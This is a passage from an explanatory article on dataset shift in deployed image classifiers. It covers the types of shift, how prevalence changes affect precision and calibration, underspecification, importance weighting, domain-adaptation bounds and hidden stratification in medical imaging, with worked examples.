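# Dataset Shift in Deployed Image Classifiers: Causes, Detection and Reporting

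## What is dataset shift in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, sound or cracked weld, or healthy or diseased retina. Dataset shift is any difference between the images and labels that developers used to build the classifier and those that occur in use. The accuracy reported with a classifier was measured on the developers' images, so it may not hold for the users' images.

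### Training, testing and deployment

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers split a collection of images labelled by people into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm repeatedly runs the training images through the network, measures how far each output is from the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers use the validation set to check progress during training, for instance to decide when to stop. They hold back the test set until the end, and the finished network's main score is the share of test images it labels correctly.

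Images in deployment have no labels, which makes performance in the clinic difficult or impossible to check directly, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. They add that when developers revise a model many times against the same test set, information leaks from the test set into the model, so the test score can become unrealistic before any shift has happened.

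Let x be an image, y its label, and p(x, y) their joint distribution, which is the probability of each image-label pair. A classifier's true error rate is an average over p(x, y), which the test score estimates from a sample. If a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images right, the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. That margin is only guaranteed for images from the same p(x, y). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips. The change can't be detected from the pictures alone, and the classifier is now wrong wherever it used to be right.

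Dataset shift may even change how models rank against each other. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared 15 encoders, networks that turn an image (here of white blood cells) into a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use. Accuracy on familiar data did not predict which encoders would stay accurate on data from a different scanner.

Dataset shift exists whenever the joint distribution p(x, y) of images x and labels y differs between training and deployment. It concerns the whole stream of images and needs no opponent, unlike an adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately alters particular images to make a particular classifier fail.

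### Three ways for the distribution to change

Probability theory lets anyone split the joint distribution in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the image. In the other factorization, p(y) is how common each class is, and p(x|y) describes what images of a given class look like. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

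Covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable) means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them. The images look different, but a cartoon cat is still labelled a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In medicine, the usual causes are a new scanner, a new imaging protocol or a different mix of patients, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024).

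In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not, so classes become more or less common but the images within each class look the same as before. Training sets often have the same number of images per class, say 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, but people's own photos are not balanced this way. Medical researchers call label shift "prevalence shift", prevalence being the share of people who have the disease. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) presents RARE25, a public competition built around this kind of shift. Entrants had to detect early cancer in endoscopy images of Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises cancer risk. About 5% of the training images (158 of 3,095) showed the abnormal growth. The organisers scored the entries at one abnormal image per hundred normal ones, which is closer to what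 endoscopists see in routine surveillance.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same image should now get a different label. A classifier that sorts clothes into fashionable and unfashionable will encounter it within a few seasons. In medicine it happens when a new guideline changes the boundary between healthy and ill, or when two hospitals grade the same scan on slightly different scales. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, regard it as the hardest of the three types. If p(x) is unchanged, as with the flipped cats and dogs, the images alone give no evidence of the shift, and somebody has to collect new labels to detect it.

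### Acquisition shift and subpopulation shift

Two forms of covariate shift come up so often with images that they have names of their own.

Acquisition shift comes from a change of camera, scanner, settings or image processing. Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) opens with a company that has written recognition software for its own cameras and wants to know whether selling it for use on other cameras will cause problems. Storkey treats the recorded image as a function of an underlying scene that nobody observes directly. The scene can stay the same while the function changes, for example because a second camera uses a different curve to convert brightness to pixel values. Castro and colleagues apply the same idea to medical imaging, with the patient's anatomy as the hidden scene.

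Dataset shift can come from something as ordinary as how images are photographed. In a case from industry, *From Benchmark to Deployment* (2026) tested a fabric classifier on photographs of archive swatches, which had measuring rulers at the edges and a framing absent from the training images. The classifier identified 58.0% of the swatches correctly across seven classes. Varying scale and framing more strongly in training, and averaging predictions over several crops of each image, recovered 13.5 percentage points of accuracy, so the way the swatches were photographed probably caused a good part of the problem.

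Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups already present in the training data. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of images from one group of patients and 70% from another. If the mix changes from 90:10 to 50:50, its overall accuracy falls from 92.5% to 82.5%, even though the classifier has not changed. Storkey's chapter gives a manufacturing example, in which a product comes from several factories and the share from each varies with the retailer's supply chain. The problem is worse under hidden stratification, where a class contains unrecorded subgroups on which the classifier performs very differently.

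### Which factor stays fixed?

Both ways of splitting p(x, y) are valid for any data, so the algebra cannot tell anyone which factor will hold still when the world changes. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that the direction of cause and effect can. Their assumption is that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. Take handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so the label causes the picture. If people start writing more 7s, a 7 still looks like a 7: p(x|y) is stable. But p(y|x) is not, because Bayes' rule builds it out of p(y):

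p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

If 7s become more common in a set of handwritten digits, an ambiguous squiggle between 1 and 7 is more likely to be a 7 than it was before, so p(y|x) changes. This happens because the label causes the image: the writer chooses a digit and then draws it. In tasks where the image causes the label, p(y|x) should stay the same when the mix of images changes.

Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether someone could change the label by editing the image. If the label for a photograph of a skin lesion is a biopsy result, editing the photograph doesn't change it. The cancer causes the appearance, so a change in how common melanoma is will leave p(x|y) unchanged. If the label is a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" from looking at the photograph, an edit could change it, so the image causes the label. The kind of shift developers should expect therefore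 depends on the source of the label, even when the photographs are the same. Some labels are hard to classify this way. For example, a radiology report looks like a reading of the scan, but the radiologist may also have had blood results.

The distinction between covariate shift and label shift matters less when the label is obvious from the image. For a clear photograph of a cat, p(y|x) is almost exactly 1 however common cats are, so label shift also satisfies the definition of covariate shift. The distinction matters a great deal for ambiguous images, which are common in medicine.

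Real shifts seldom involve only one type. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on scans from a powerful research MRI machine, mostly of older patients, and then used clinically on weaker machines. The change of machine alters image quality, and the change in patients' ages alters brain size and the frequency of different tumours. (Their model outlines tumours, but a classifier would face the same changes.) The literature disagrees on how common such mixtures are. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both factors at once were rarer than the pure types, and considered them impossible to solve. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide that accompanies a software toolkit for checking image data, states that real events often involve all three types together. Neither source gives figures. The second view seems more likely to hold for deployed image classifiers, if only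 because a new hospital usually brings both new machines and new patients.

### Measuring performance, and what prevalence does to it

A classifier for two classes, diseased and healthy, usually outputs a score between 0 and 1. The operating threshold is the score above which the output counts as a positive. Once somebody has fixed it, four measures follow:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all images that the classifier gets right.
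- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of diseased cases that it flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of healthy cases that it leaves alone.
- **Precision**, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that really are diseased.

Sensitivity looks only at diseased cases and specificity only at healthy ones, so under pure label shift both stay where they are. Precision mixes the two groups and moves with prevalence. Take a classifier with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, run it on 10,000 images, and let prevalence fall from 10% to 1%:

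| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Diseased images flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy images | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Healthy images flagged | 900 | 990 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 50% | 8.3% |

At 10% prevalence every second alarm is real. At 1% about one in twelve is, and anyone who watches only accuracy will notice nothing. (Accuracy stays at exactly 90% because sensitivity and specificity are equal. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 it would actually rise, from 93.5% to 94.9%, while precision fell from 64% to 14%.)

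One RARE25 team reported 97.25% accuracy, 0.656 recall and 0.778 precision on images held out from the training set. These figures correspond to finding 21 of 32 abnormal images, with six false alarms. Labelling every image "normal" would have given an accuracy of about 95%.

The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because it compares one image from each class, prevalence does not affect it, which makes it useful for telling shifts apart. Another RARE25 team had an average AUC of 0.946 in cross-validation, which tests on held-back portions of the training data, and 0.771 on a separate development set. A change in prevalence alone cannot explain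 that drop, so the images themselves must have differed. The team attributed the drop to differences in imaging conditions and centres. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals and the organisers' evaluation images from twelve centres, although every image came from the same model of endoscopy system. At a sensitivity of 90%, that team's precision on the development set was 1.1%, barely better than the 1% expected from flagging images at random when one in a hundred is abnormal.

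A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out positive. Prevalence shift breaks calibration even when the ranking of cases stays the same. In the worked example, a flagged image had a 50% probability of being positive before the shift and 8.3% after it, so a classifier that still reports 50% is badly overconfident. *AdaptAD* (2026) moved models for staging Alzheimer's disease from a cohort in which 48% of participants were impaired to one with 26%, and calibration suffered more than the ability to tell the stages apart. Yet every method scored higher on the new cohort, which had many clearly normal participants. A shift can therefore raise the headline score while making the stated probabilities less reliable.

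### Where the names come from

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, in a paper that proposed importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test data. The term "dataset shift" came from a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, which used it for any difference in the joint distribution between training and test data.

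By 2012, researchers were using inconsistent terms for dataset shift. In a review that year, Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed at least six names for it, including "changing environments" and "fracture points". They found one paper with two definitions of covariate shift that were not equivalent, and another that defined it as a change in p(y|x), which most authors require to stay fixed. Their review reserved "covariate shift" for problems where the image causes the label and "prior probability shift" for problems where the label causes the image. Many later writers have kept the formulas but dropped that restriction.

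| Common term | Name in Castro and colleagues | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Population shift | Feature shift, population drift |
| Label shift | Prevalence shift | Prior probability shift, target shift, semantic shift |
| Concept shift | Annotation shift | Concept drift, class definition change |
| Acquisition shift | Acquisition shift | Domain shift |

Recent work defines the types of dataset shift inconsistently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the standard definitions of label and concept shift, while *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls a change in p(y) "semantic shift" and links it to the appearance of classes that were absent from training. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the labels while the distribution of images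 stays the same. This definition describes concept shift in the usual sense, because if p(y) changes while p(x) is fixed, p(y|x) must change too. Roschewitz and colleagues write at one point that label shift preserves p(y|x), but their method relies on p(x|y) staying the same.

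## Why does a change in the images lower accuracy?

Under pure covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. A classifier that labeled every possible image correctly would therefore lose no accuracy, but real classifiers often lose a lot.

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, measured how far real classifiers are from a perfect one. They fitted separate generative models to photographs of the faces of cats, dogs and wild animals, then drew synthetic images from the models. Because they could compute the exact probability of each synthetic image under each class, they could use Bayes' rule to get the best possible classifier for these images, which is right 99.77% of the time. Five ordinary neural networks trained on 50,000 of the images scored between 97.0% and 98.0%. But when the researchers added random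 noise to the pixels, accuracy fell to about 77%.

Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since noise can make an image ambiguous for any classifier. More generally, covariate shift lowers the best achievable accuracy when it makes blurred or borderline images more common, and better training can't prevent this. The rest of the loss depends on what a classifier can learn from its training images.

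### Few training images, or none

Training lowers the average error over the training images, so errors on common kinds of image count for more than errors on rare kinds. Consider a classifier for a wildlife camera with 1,000 training images, 900 taken by day and 100 by night. If the model is too simple to fit both kinds, training will favour the daytime images at the expense of the night ones. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the textbook example of a straight line fitted to points that lie along a curve. The line can't follow the whole curve, and it fits best where the points are densest. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule.

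A large neural network can fit all 1,000 images without compromise, but it still has only 100 images to learn from when it comes to how a badger looks in the dark. If it is right on 96% of new daytime images and 70% of new night images, moving the camera to a site where 70% of the images are taken at night lowers the network's accuracy from 93.4% to 77.8%.

A deployed classifier may receive a kind of image that is missing from its training set. Suppose the new site also has an infrared camera, and the training set contains no infrared images. Two labelling rules could then agree on every training image but disagree on the infrared ones, and no algorithm could determine from the training data which rule is right. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that two situations can produce identical training observations and still need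 different predictions in deployment. The classifier's predictions on infrared images then depend on things nobody chose for that purpose, such as the network's design and its random starting weights.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A classifier's random starting weights affect its accuracy on changed images a good deal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers with equally good scores on held-out images from the training distribution. Because these scores don't distinguish the classifiers, chance determines which one the developers get.

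To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices). They also took a larger network, BiT, which had already been trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, and retrained its final stage 30 times. They then measured the accuracy of every copy on ordinary test images, on artificially damaged versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

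| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of the ResNet-50 scored nearly the same on ordinary images. On pixelated images, the spread in their scores was 24 times as wide, and a copy's score on ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on pixelated ones. Two copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ordinary test images from the same classes.

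The table also shows that underspecification leaves most of the loss unexplained. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds is 2.4 points. Most of the loss is common to all 50 copies, so it comes from the training recipe and the data. The seed adds a smaller, unpredictable part. A developer who trains several copies and picks the one that does best on damaged images would gain a few points at most.

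D'Amour and colleagues ran the same test on ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. The AUC varied more between copies on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new-camera sample was smaller (287 images against 3,712), but not by enough to explain the difference. Two of the copies were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar cameras but clearly differently on the unfamiliar one. The evidence was weaker for a skin-condition classifier. Its accuracy on skin type IV varied between copies more than chance would suggest, but sampling noise could account for the variation on types II, III and V. The image experiments covered general photographs and medical images, but not wildlife, satellite or factory images.

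A classifier can fail because its training data favor a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. Every well-trained copy of the classifier should then go wrong in the same way. Underspecification is a different kind of failure, in which the training data contain too little evidence to choose between a good rule and a bad one.

### Weighting the training images

If the trouble is that training images come in the wrong proportions, an obvious correction is to count some of them more than others. Importance weighting, the method that Shimodaira proposed in 2000, does this, and the algebra behind it is short. Let p_train(x) and p_dep(x) be the probabilities of image x in training and in deployment, and let L(x) be the classifier's expected loss on x, for example its chance of being wrong. The classifier's average loss in deployment, R_dep, is

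R_dep = Σ p_dep(x) L(x)

where the sum runs over all images. Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) changes nothing:

R_dep = Σ p_train(x) · [p_dep(x) / p_train(x)] · L(x)

This is an average over the training distribution in which each image counts with weight

w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_train(x)

So labelled training images and the right weights are enough to compute the average loss in deployment, without any deployment labels. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) derive the identity this way in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* and state what it requires.

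One requirement is that L(x) is the same in both places, which holds only if the correct labels have not changed (pure covariate shift). Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, point out that no statistical test can verify this assumption, so anyone relying on it has to justify it from knowledge of the task.

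The other requirement is coverage, also known as the support, overlap or positivity assumption, which means that p_train(x) must be above zero wherever p_dep(x) is. Every kind of image that occurs in deployment must have had some chance of occurring in training. Where coverage fails, w(x) requires dividing by zero, but the weighted average can still be computed because it has no term for the missing images. If 5% of deployment images come from the infrared camera, the average can look fine while the classifier gets all of them wrong. D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification itself as a lack of positivity.

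Because almost every photograph is unique, people check coverage by attributes, such as day or night and the make of the camera, rather than image by image. They can therefore miss a gap in coverage when nobody recorded the relevant attribute.

In the wildlife example, coverage holds for day and night. Training is 90% day and 10% night, and deployment is 30% day and 70% night. If the pictures within each group look the same as before, the weights are

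- day: 0.30 / 0.90 = 1/3
- night: 0.70 / 0.10 = 7

In a validation set of 1,000 images with the same 900:100 mix, the classifier gets 864 of the day images and 70 of the night images right. Applying these weights gives 864 × 1/3 + 70 × 7 = 288 + 490 = 778 out of 1,000, so the accuracy at the new site is 77.8%.

The weights were easy to find here because someone had recorded the time of day. Without such records, developers can train a second classifier to tell deployment images from training images and compute the weights from its output. If d(x) is the classifier's probability that image x comes from deployment, and the two sets are the same size, then w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x)). With 1,000 images in each set, 700 deployment images and 100 training images were taken at night, so d = 7/8 for a night image and the weight is 7, as before.

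### What the weights cost

Weighting makes results noisier, because a few images carry most of the total. The effective sample size expresses this cost as a number of images:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, Σw = 900 × 1/3 + 100 × 7 = 1,000, and Σw² = 900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49 = 5,000. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 5,000 = 200, so the 1,000 labelled images give about as precise an estimate as 200 from the new site would. The standard error of the 77.8% estimate is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 images from the new site.

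Maia Polo and Vicente connect the effective sample size to learning as well as measurement. They express it as a fraction of the whole sample (0.2 here) and rework an earlier bound on how far the true deployment error can exceed the weighted training error, so that the bound grows as one over the square root of that fraction. They also prove that, in the limit of a large sample, describing the images by more attributes can never raise the fraction. Usually it falls quickly. Suppose a second attribute, such as whether there is snow on the ground, is independent of the time of day and also shifts from 90:10 to 30:70. The fraction becomes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 40 images out of 1,000. A third such attribute leaves 8 images, and photographs differ in far more than three ways.

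Many of those differences have nothing to do with the label, so weighting for them is unnecessary. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network to produce a representation (a shorter vector of numbers computed from the image) that keeps what matters for the label, and then compute the weights from it. In their proofs, the difficulty of estimating the weights depends on the length of the representation, not on the number of inputs. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. The favourable proofs assume that the representation keeps everything relevant to the label, but a network trained on 900 day images and 100 night ones may well lose some of it.

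One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) treats the choice of exponent as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. With an exponent of one half, the weights in the example become about 0.58 and 2.65, and the effective sample size rises from 200 to 615. But night images then make up only 34% of the total weight, compared with 10% of the training set and 70% of the images at the new site.

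### Why weighting does little for large networks

So far the weights have served mainly to evaluate a classifier, but their original purpose was to train one by minimising the weighted loss instead of the ordinary loss. This works for the straight line and the curve, because points with larger weights pull the line towards them. For large neural networks, it often has almost no effect.

Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They trained versions of it with 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, each for 1,000 passes over 10,000 images. Early in training, the weighting clearly affected how many test images the network labelled "dog". By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 models agreed on the label of a test image,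 compared with 78% of models trained with the same weighting but different random seeds.

The explanation lies in the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Say the network classifies an image correctly with margin m, a measure of how far the image lies on the right side of the decision boundary. For large m the loss on that image is about e^(−m). A weight of 7 turns this into

7 e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 1.95))

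because the natural logarithm of 7 is 1.95. The weight has the same effect as moving the image 1.95 units closer to the boundary. Once the network labels every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, so the margins keep growing and a fixed 1.95 matters less and less. In the end the boundary depends only on the training images nearest to it.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a simpler explanation in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an image a weight of 7 is equivalent to including seven copies of it. If the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest images on both sides, adding copies of an image does not move the boundary.

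Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate a linear classifier's training data, the weights change how fast training approaches the final boundary, but not where that boundary is. If no straight boundary separates the data, the weights do change the solution. Even with separable data, training approaches the final boundary very slowly, with the remaining gap shrinking as one over the logarithm of the number of training steps, so ordinary training runs may stop while the weights still matter. When Byrd and Lipton retrained BERT, a language model, on a new task, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, and developers usually stop after three or four. The size of the effect then depends on when training stops, and developers don't choose the stopping point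 to match w(x).

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network, restored some of the effect of importance weighting. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but not dropout, which switches off random units during training. Discarding images from one class also changed the network's predictions, and they suggested it as an alternative to weighting for large training sets. In the wildlife example, a 30:70 mix of day to night images would require keeping all 100 night images and only 43 of the 900 day images.

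Later work disagreed about whether the method could be fixed. Wang and colleagues attributed its failure to cross-entropy's exponential tail rather than the size of the network. They used a loss that falls off more slowly, as a power of the margin, and proved that for linear classifiers the final boundary then does depend on the weights. They also trained networks to 100% training accuracy on a cat-and-dog set with ten cats for every dog and on a hair-colour task using portraits with very uneven groups. In these experiments, the new loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy, and weights larger than the theoretical w(x) worked better still. After careful tuning, however, a rival loss scored about 2% higher on the cats and dogs, which was within the margin of error, and plain cross-entropy with images discarded to balance the groups was a strong competitor.

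Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic result, covering weights that change during training, in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They proved that a very wide network trained with almost any such scheme makes nearly the same predictions as one trained with ERM (empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary unweighted training). Regularisation can help only if it is strong enough to noticeably lower accuracy on the training set. Their theorems apply to idealised, extremely wide networks, and they don't rule out using a different loss function, as Wang and colleagues did.

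The two results are reasonably consistent. Weights affect a large network's training when something keeps it from fitting the training set in the usual way, such as an early stop, strong regularisation or a different loss. None of this affects the use of weights for measurement, so the 77.8% estimate is equally good however the developers trained the network. Even with a loss that preserves the weights' effect, the network still has only the same 100 night pictures to learn from.

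### A bound on the deployment error

Weighting needs coverage and unchanged labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can guarantee without either. Their answer for two-class problems is the best-known bound in the field. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it reads

err_dep(h) ≤ err_train(h) + ½ d + λ

Here h is the trained classifier, and err_train(h) and err_dep(h) are its error rates on new images from the training distribution and from deployment. The other two terms involve H, the set of all classifiers that the chosen kind of model could produce.

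The divergence d measures the difference between the training and deployment images in terms of how often classifiers in H disagree on them. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the training images and some fraction of the deployment images, and d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs. It can be estimated from unlabelled images from both sets, because measuring disagreement doesn't require the true labels.

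The best joint error λ is the smallest sum of training and deployment error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both training and deployment images, and we cannot find a good one for deployment from training images alone.

Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often in deployment than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The deployment error of h is therefore at most err_train(h) + ½ d plus the error rates of h* in training and deployment, which sum to λ.

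When all the cat and dog labels flip, d is zero, and every classifier's error rates before and after the flip add up to 1, so λ is 1. The bound therefore allows an error of 100%, and a classifier that was perfect before the flip reaches it. Under covariate shift with clear images, a good enough H makes λ small, so the increase in error that the bound allows depends almost entirely on d.

The bound can be loose because the definition of d takes the worst pair of classifiers in the whole of H, even if neither has anything to do with the task. Suppose H contains a classifier that answers "yes" to exactly the night images and another that always answers "no". They disagree on 10% of the training images and 70% of the deployment images, so ½ d is at least 0.6. With a training error of 6.6%, the bound for the wildlife classifier (reduced to two classes, say badger or not) is at least 66.6%, but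 its actual error is 22.2%. If H is rich enough to tell two cameras apart perfectly, as deep networks often are, ½ d is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, which theorists call vacuous. *Transferability in Deep Learning*, a 2022 survey, also attributes the looseness to taking the maximum over both classifiers, and describes a tighter alternative, the disparity discrepancy, which fixes one of the pair to be the classifier in use.

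Breitholtz and Johansson list further obstacles for neural networks:

- Finding the worst pair in H is computationally out of reach, and an approximate search gives a value that is too low, which is no use in an upper bound.
- Nobody can estimate λ without deployment labels.
- The omitted sampling term grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many images the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million, modest for a modern network, and 100,000 unlabelled images from each side, that term alone is about 62, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

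They reviewed 25 published bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated its bound's full numerical value. They then computed four bounds themselves on two image tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, designed so that covariate shift and coverage held, and all four were vacuous. The bounds account for the network's complexity through the distance between its final weights and a reference set of weights, and they grow with that distance. The researchers shortened it by first training a reference network briefly on part of the data, which made some of the bounds informative. The tightest bound that needed no deployment labels was then a simple one based on importance weights, which also depends on coverage.

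A bigger change in the images does not necessarily mean a bigger loss of accuracy, although the divergence term might suggest it does. Khorasani and colleagues could test this directly because they knew the exact probabilities of their synthetic images. They used a different measure of distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Changing the proportions of cats, dogs and wild animals from equal to as uneven as 70:20:10 left accuracy between 97.4% and 97.7%, while pixel noise of a comparable divergence lowered it to 77%. Across all their conditions, the size of the divergence explained about 4% of the variation in lost accuracy. That figure comes from a few artificial shifts and from animal faces clear enough that the class proportions hardly matter. But the wildlife classifier would behave similarly. Replacing deer with foxes in its daytime images might not lower its accuracy, while a change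 of the same size towards darkness lowers it by 15 points.

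## How do imbalances in unlabelled attributes cause errors?

The wildlife classifier in the previous section lost about 16 points of accuracy when most of its pictures were taken at night. The loss was easy to predict because the pictures had time-of-day labels. Most image collections record the class of each picture and few other attributes, so nobody can say how many of the pictures came from an old camera or show a patient with a chest tube.

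An imbalance in an attribute can cause errors in two ways. The classifier may learn a rare value poorly, which has little effect on its average score until that value becomes common. It may also learn to use the attribute as a shortcut if the attribute regularly accompanies the class in training, and then misclassify images where one appears without the other.

### When a rare group becomes common

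Suppose an attribute splits the images into a common group, on which a classifier's accuracy is 0.96, and a rare group, on which it is 0.70. If the test set is 95% common group and 5% rare group, overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.947

If the mix in deployment is 60% and 40%, it is

0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.856

Overall accuracy has fallen by 9.1 points, although the classifier's accuracy on each group has not changed. The fall equals the change in the rare group's share (0.35) times the accuracy gap between the groups (0.26).

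This problem is hard to see in the test score. The rare group lowers the score by only 1.3 points, from 0.960, which a developer could easily attribute to a few hard images. The group accounts for 28% of the errors in the test set but 83% of those in deployment. Recording the attribute helps, but a test set of 1,000 images has only about 50 from the rare group, so the group's estimated accuracy of 0.70 has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

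### Subgroups inside a class

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues introduced the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subgroups inside a class in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and less solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. They expected a classifier to do badly on a subgroup that is rare, has unreliable labels, looks much like the other class, or lacks an irrelevant feature that is common in the rest of its own class.

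In one experiment, a radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures by location and appearance. An existing classifier for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of them, but only 91.1% of the cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, by these figures, more than half of the dozen or so that the classifier missed.

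A classifier can also do badly on a common subgroup if its images are hard to read and its labels are poor. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", metal hardware such as screws and plates appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases, and degenerative joint disease, the largest subgroup, in 43%. The classifier's AUC was 0.98 for the hardware and 0.76 for the joint disease, its worst result. It did worse on joint disease because the signs are often subtle, while screws are easy to see, and because the original labels had marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal.

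The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier built on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the cases it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. He then labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain.

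| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | |

Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the classifier performs worst on the patients who most need to be identified. In an emergency department, where few new arrivals have drains, its AUC would probably be closer to 0.77 than to 0.87. The example combines both mechanisms, because untreated cases are the minority and the drain is a visible sign that predicts the label.

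*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, a 2026 study of chest X-ray software, reports that human readers found 78.4% of lung opacities (cloudy areas) in images with medical devices and 90.2% in images without them. One version of the software, working alone, found 100.0% and 96.7%, respectively. A shortcut would produce the software's higher rate in images with devices, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

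### Does rarity predict errors?

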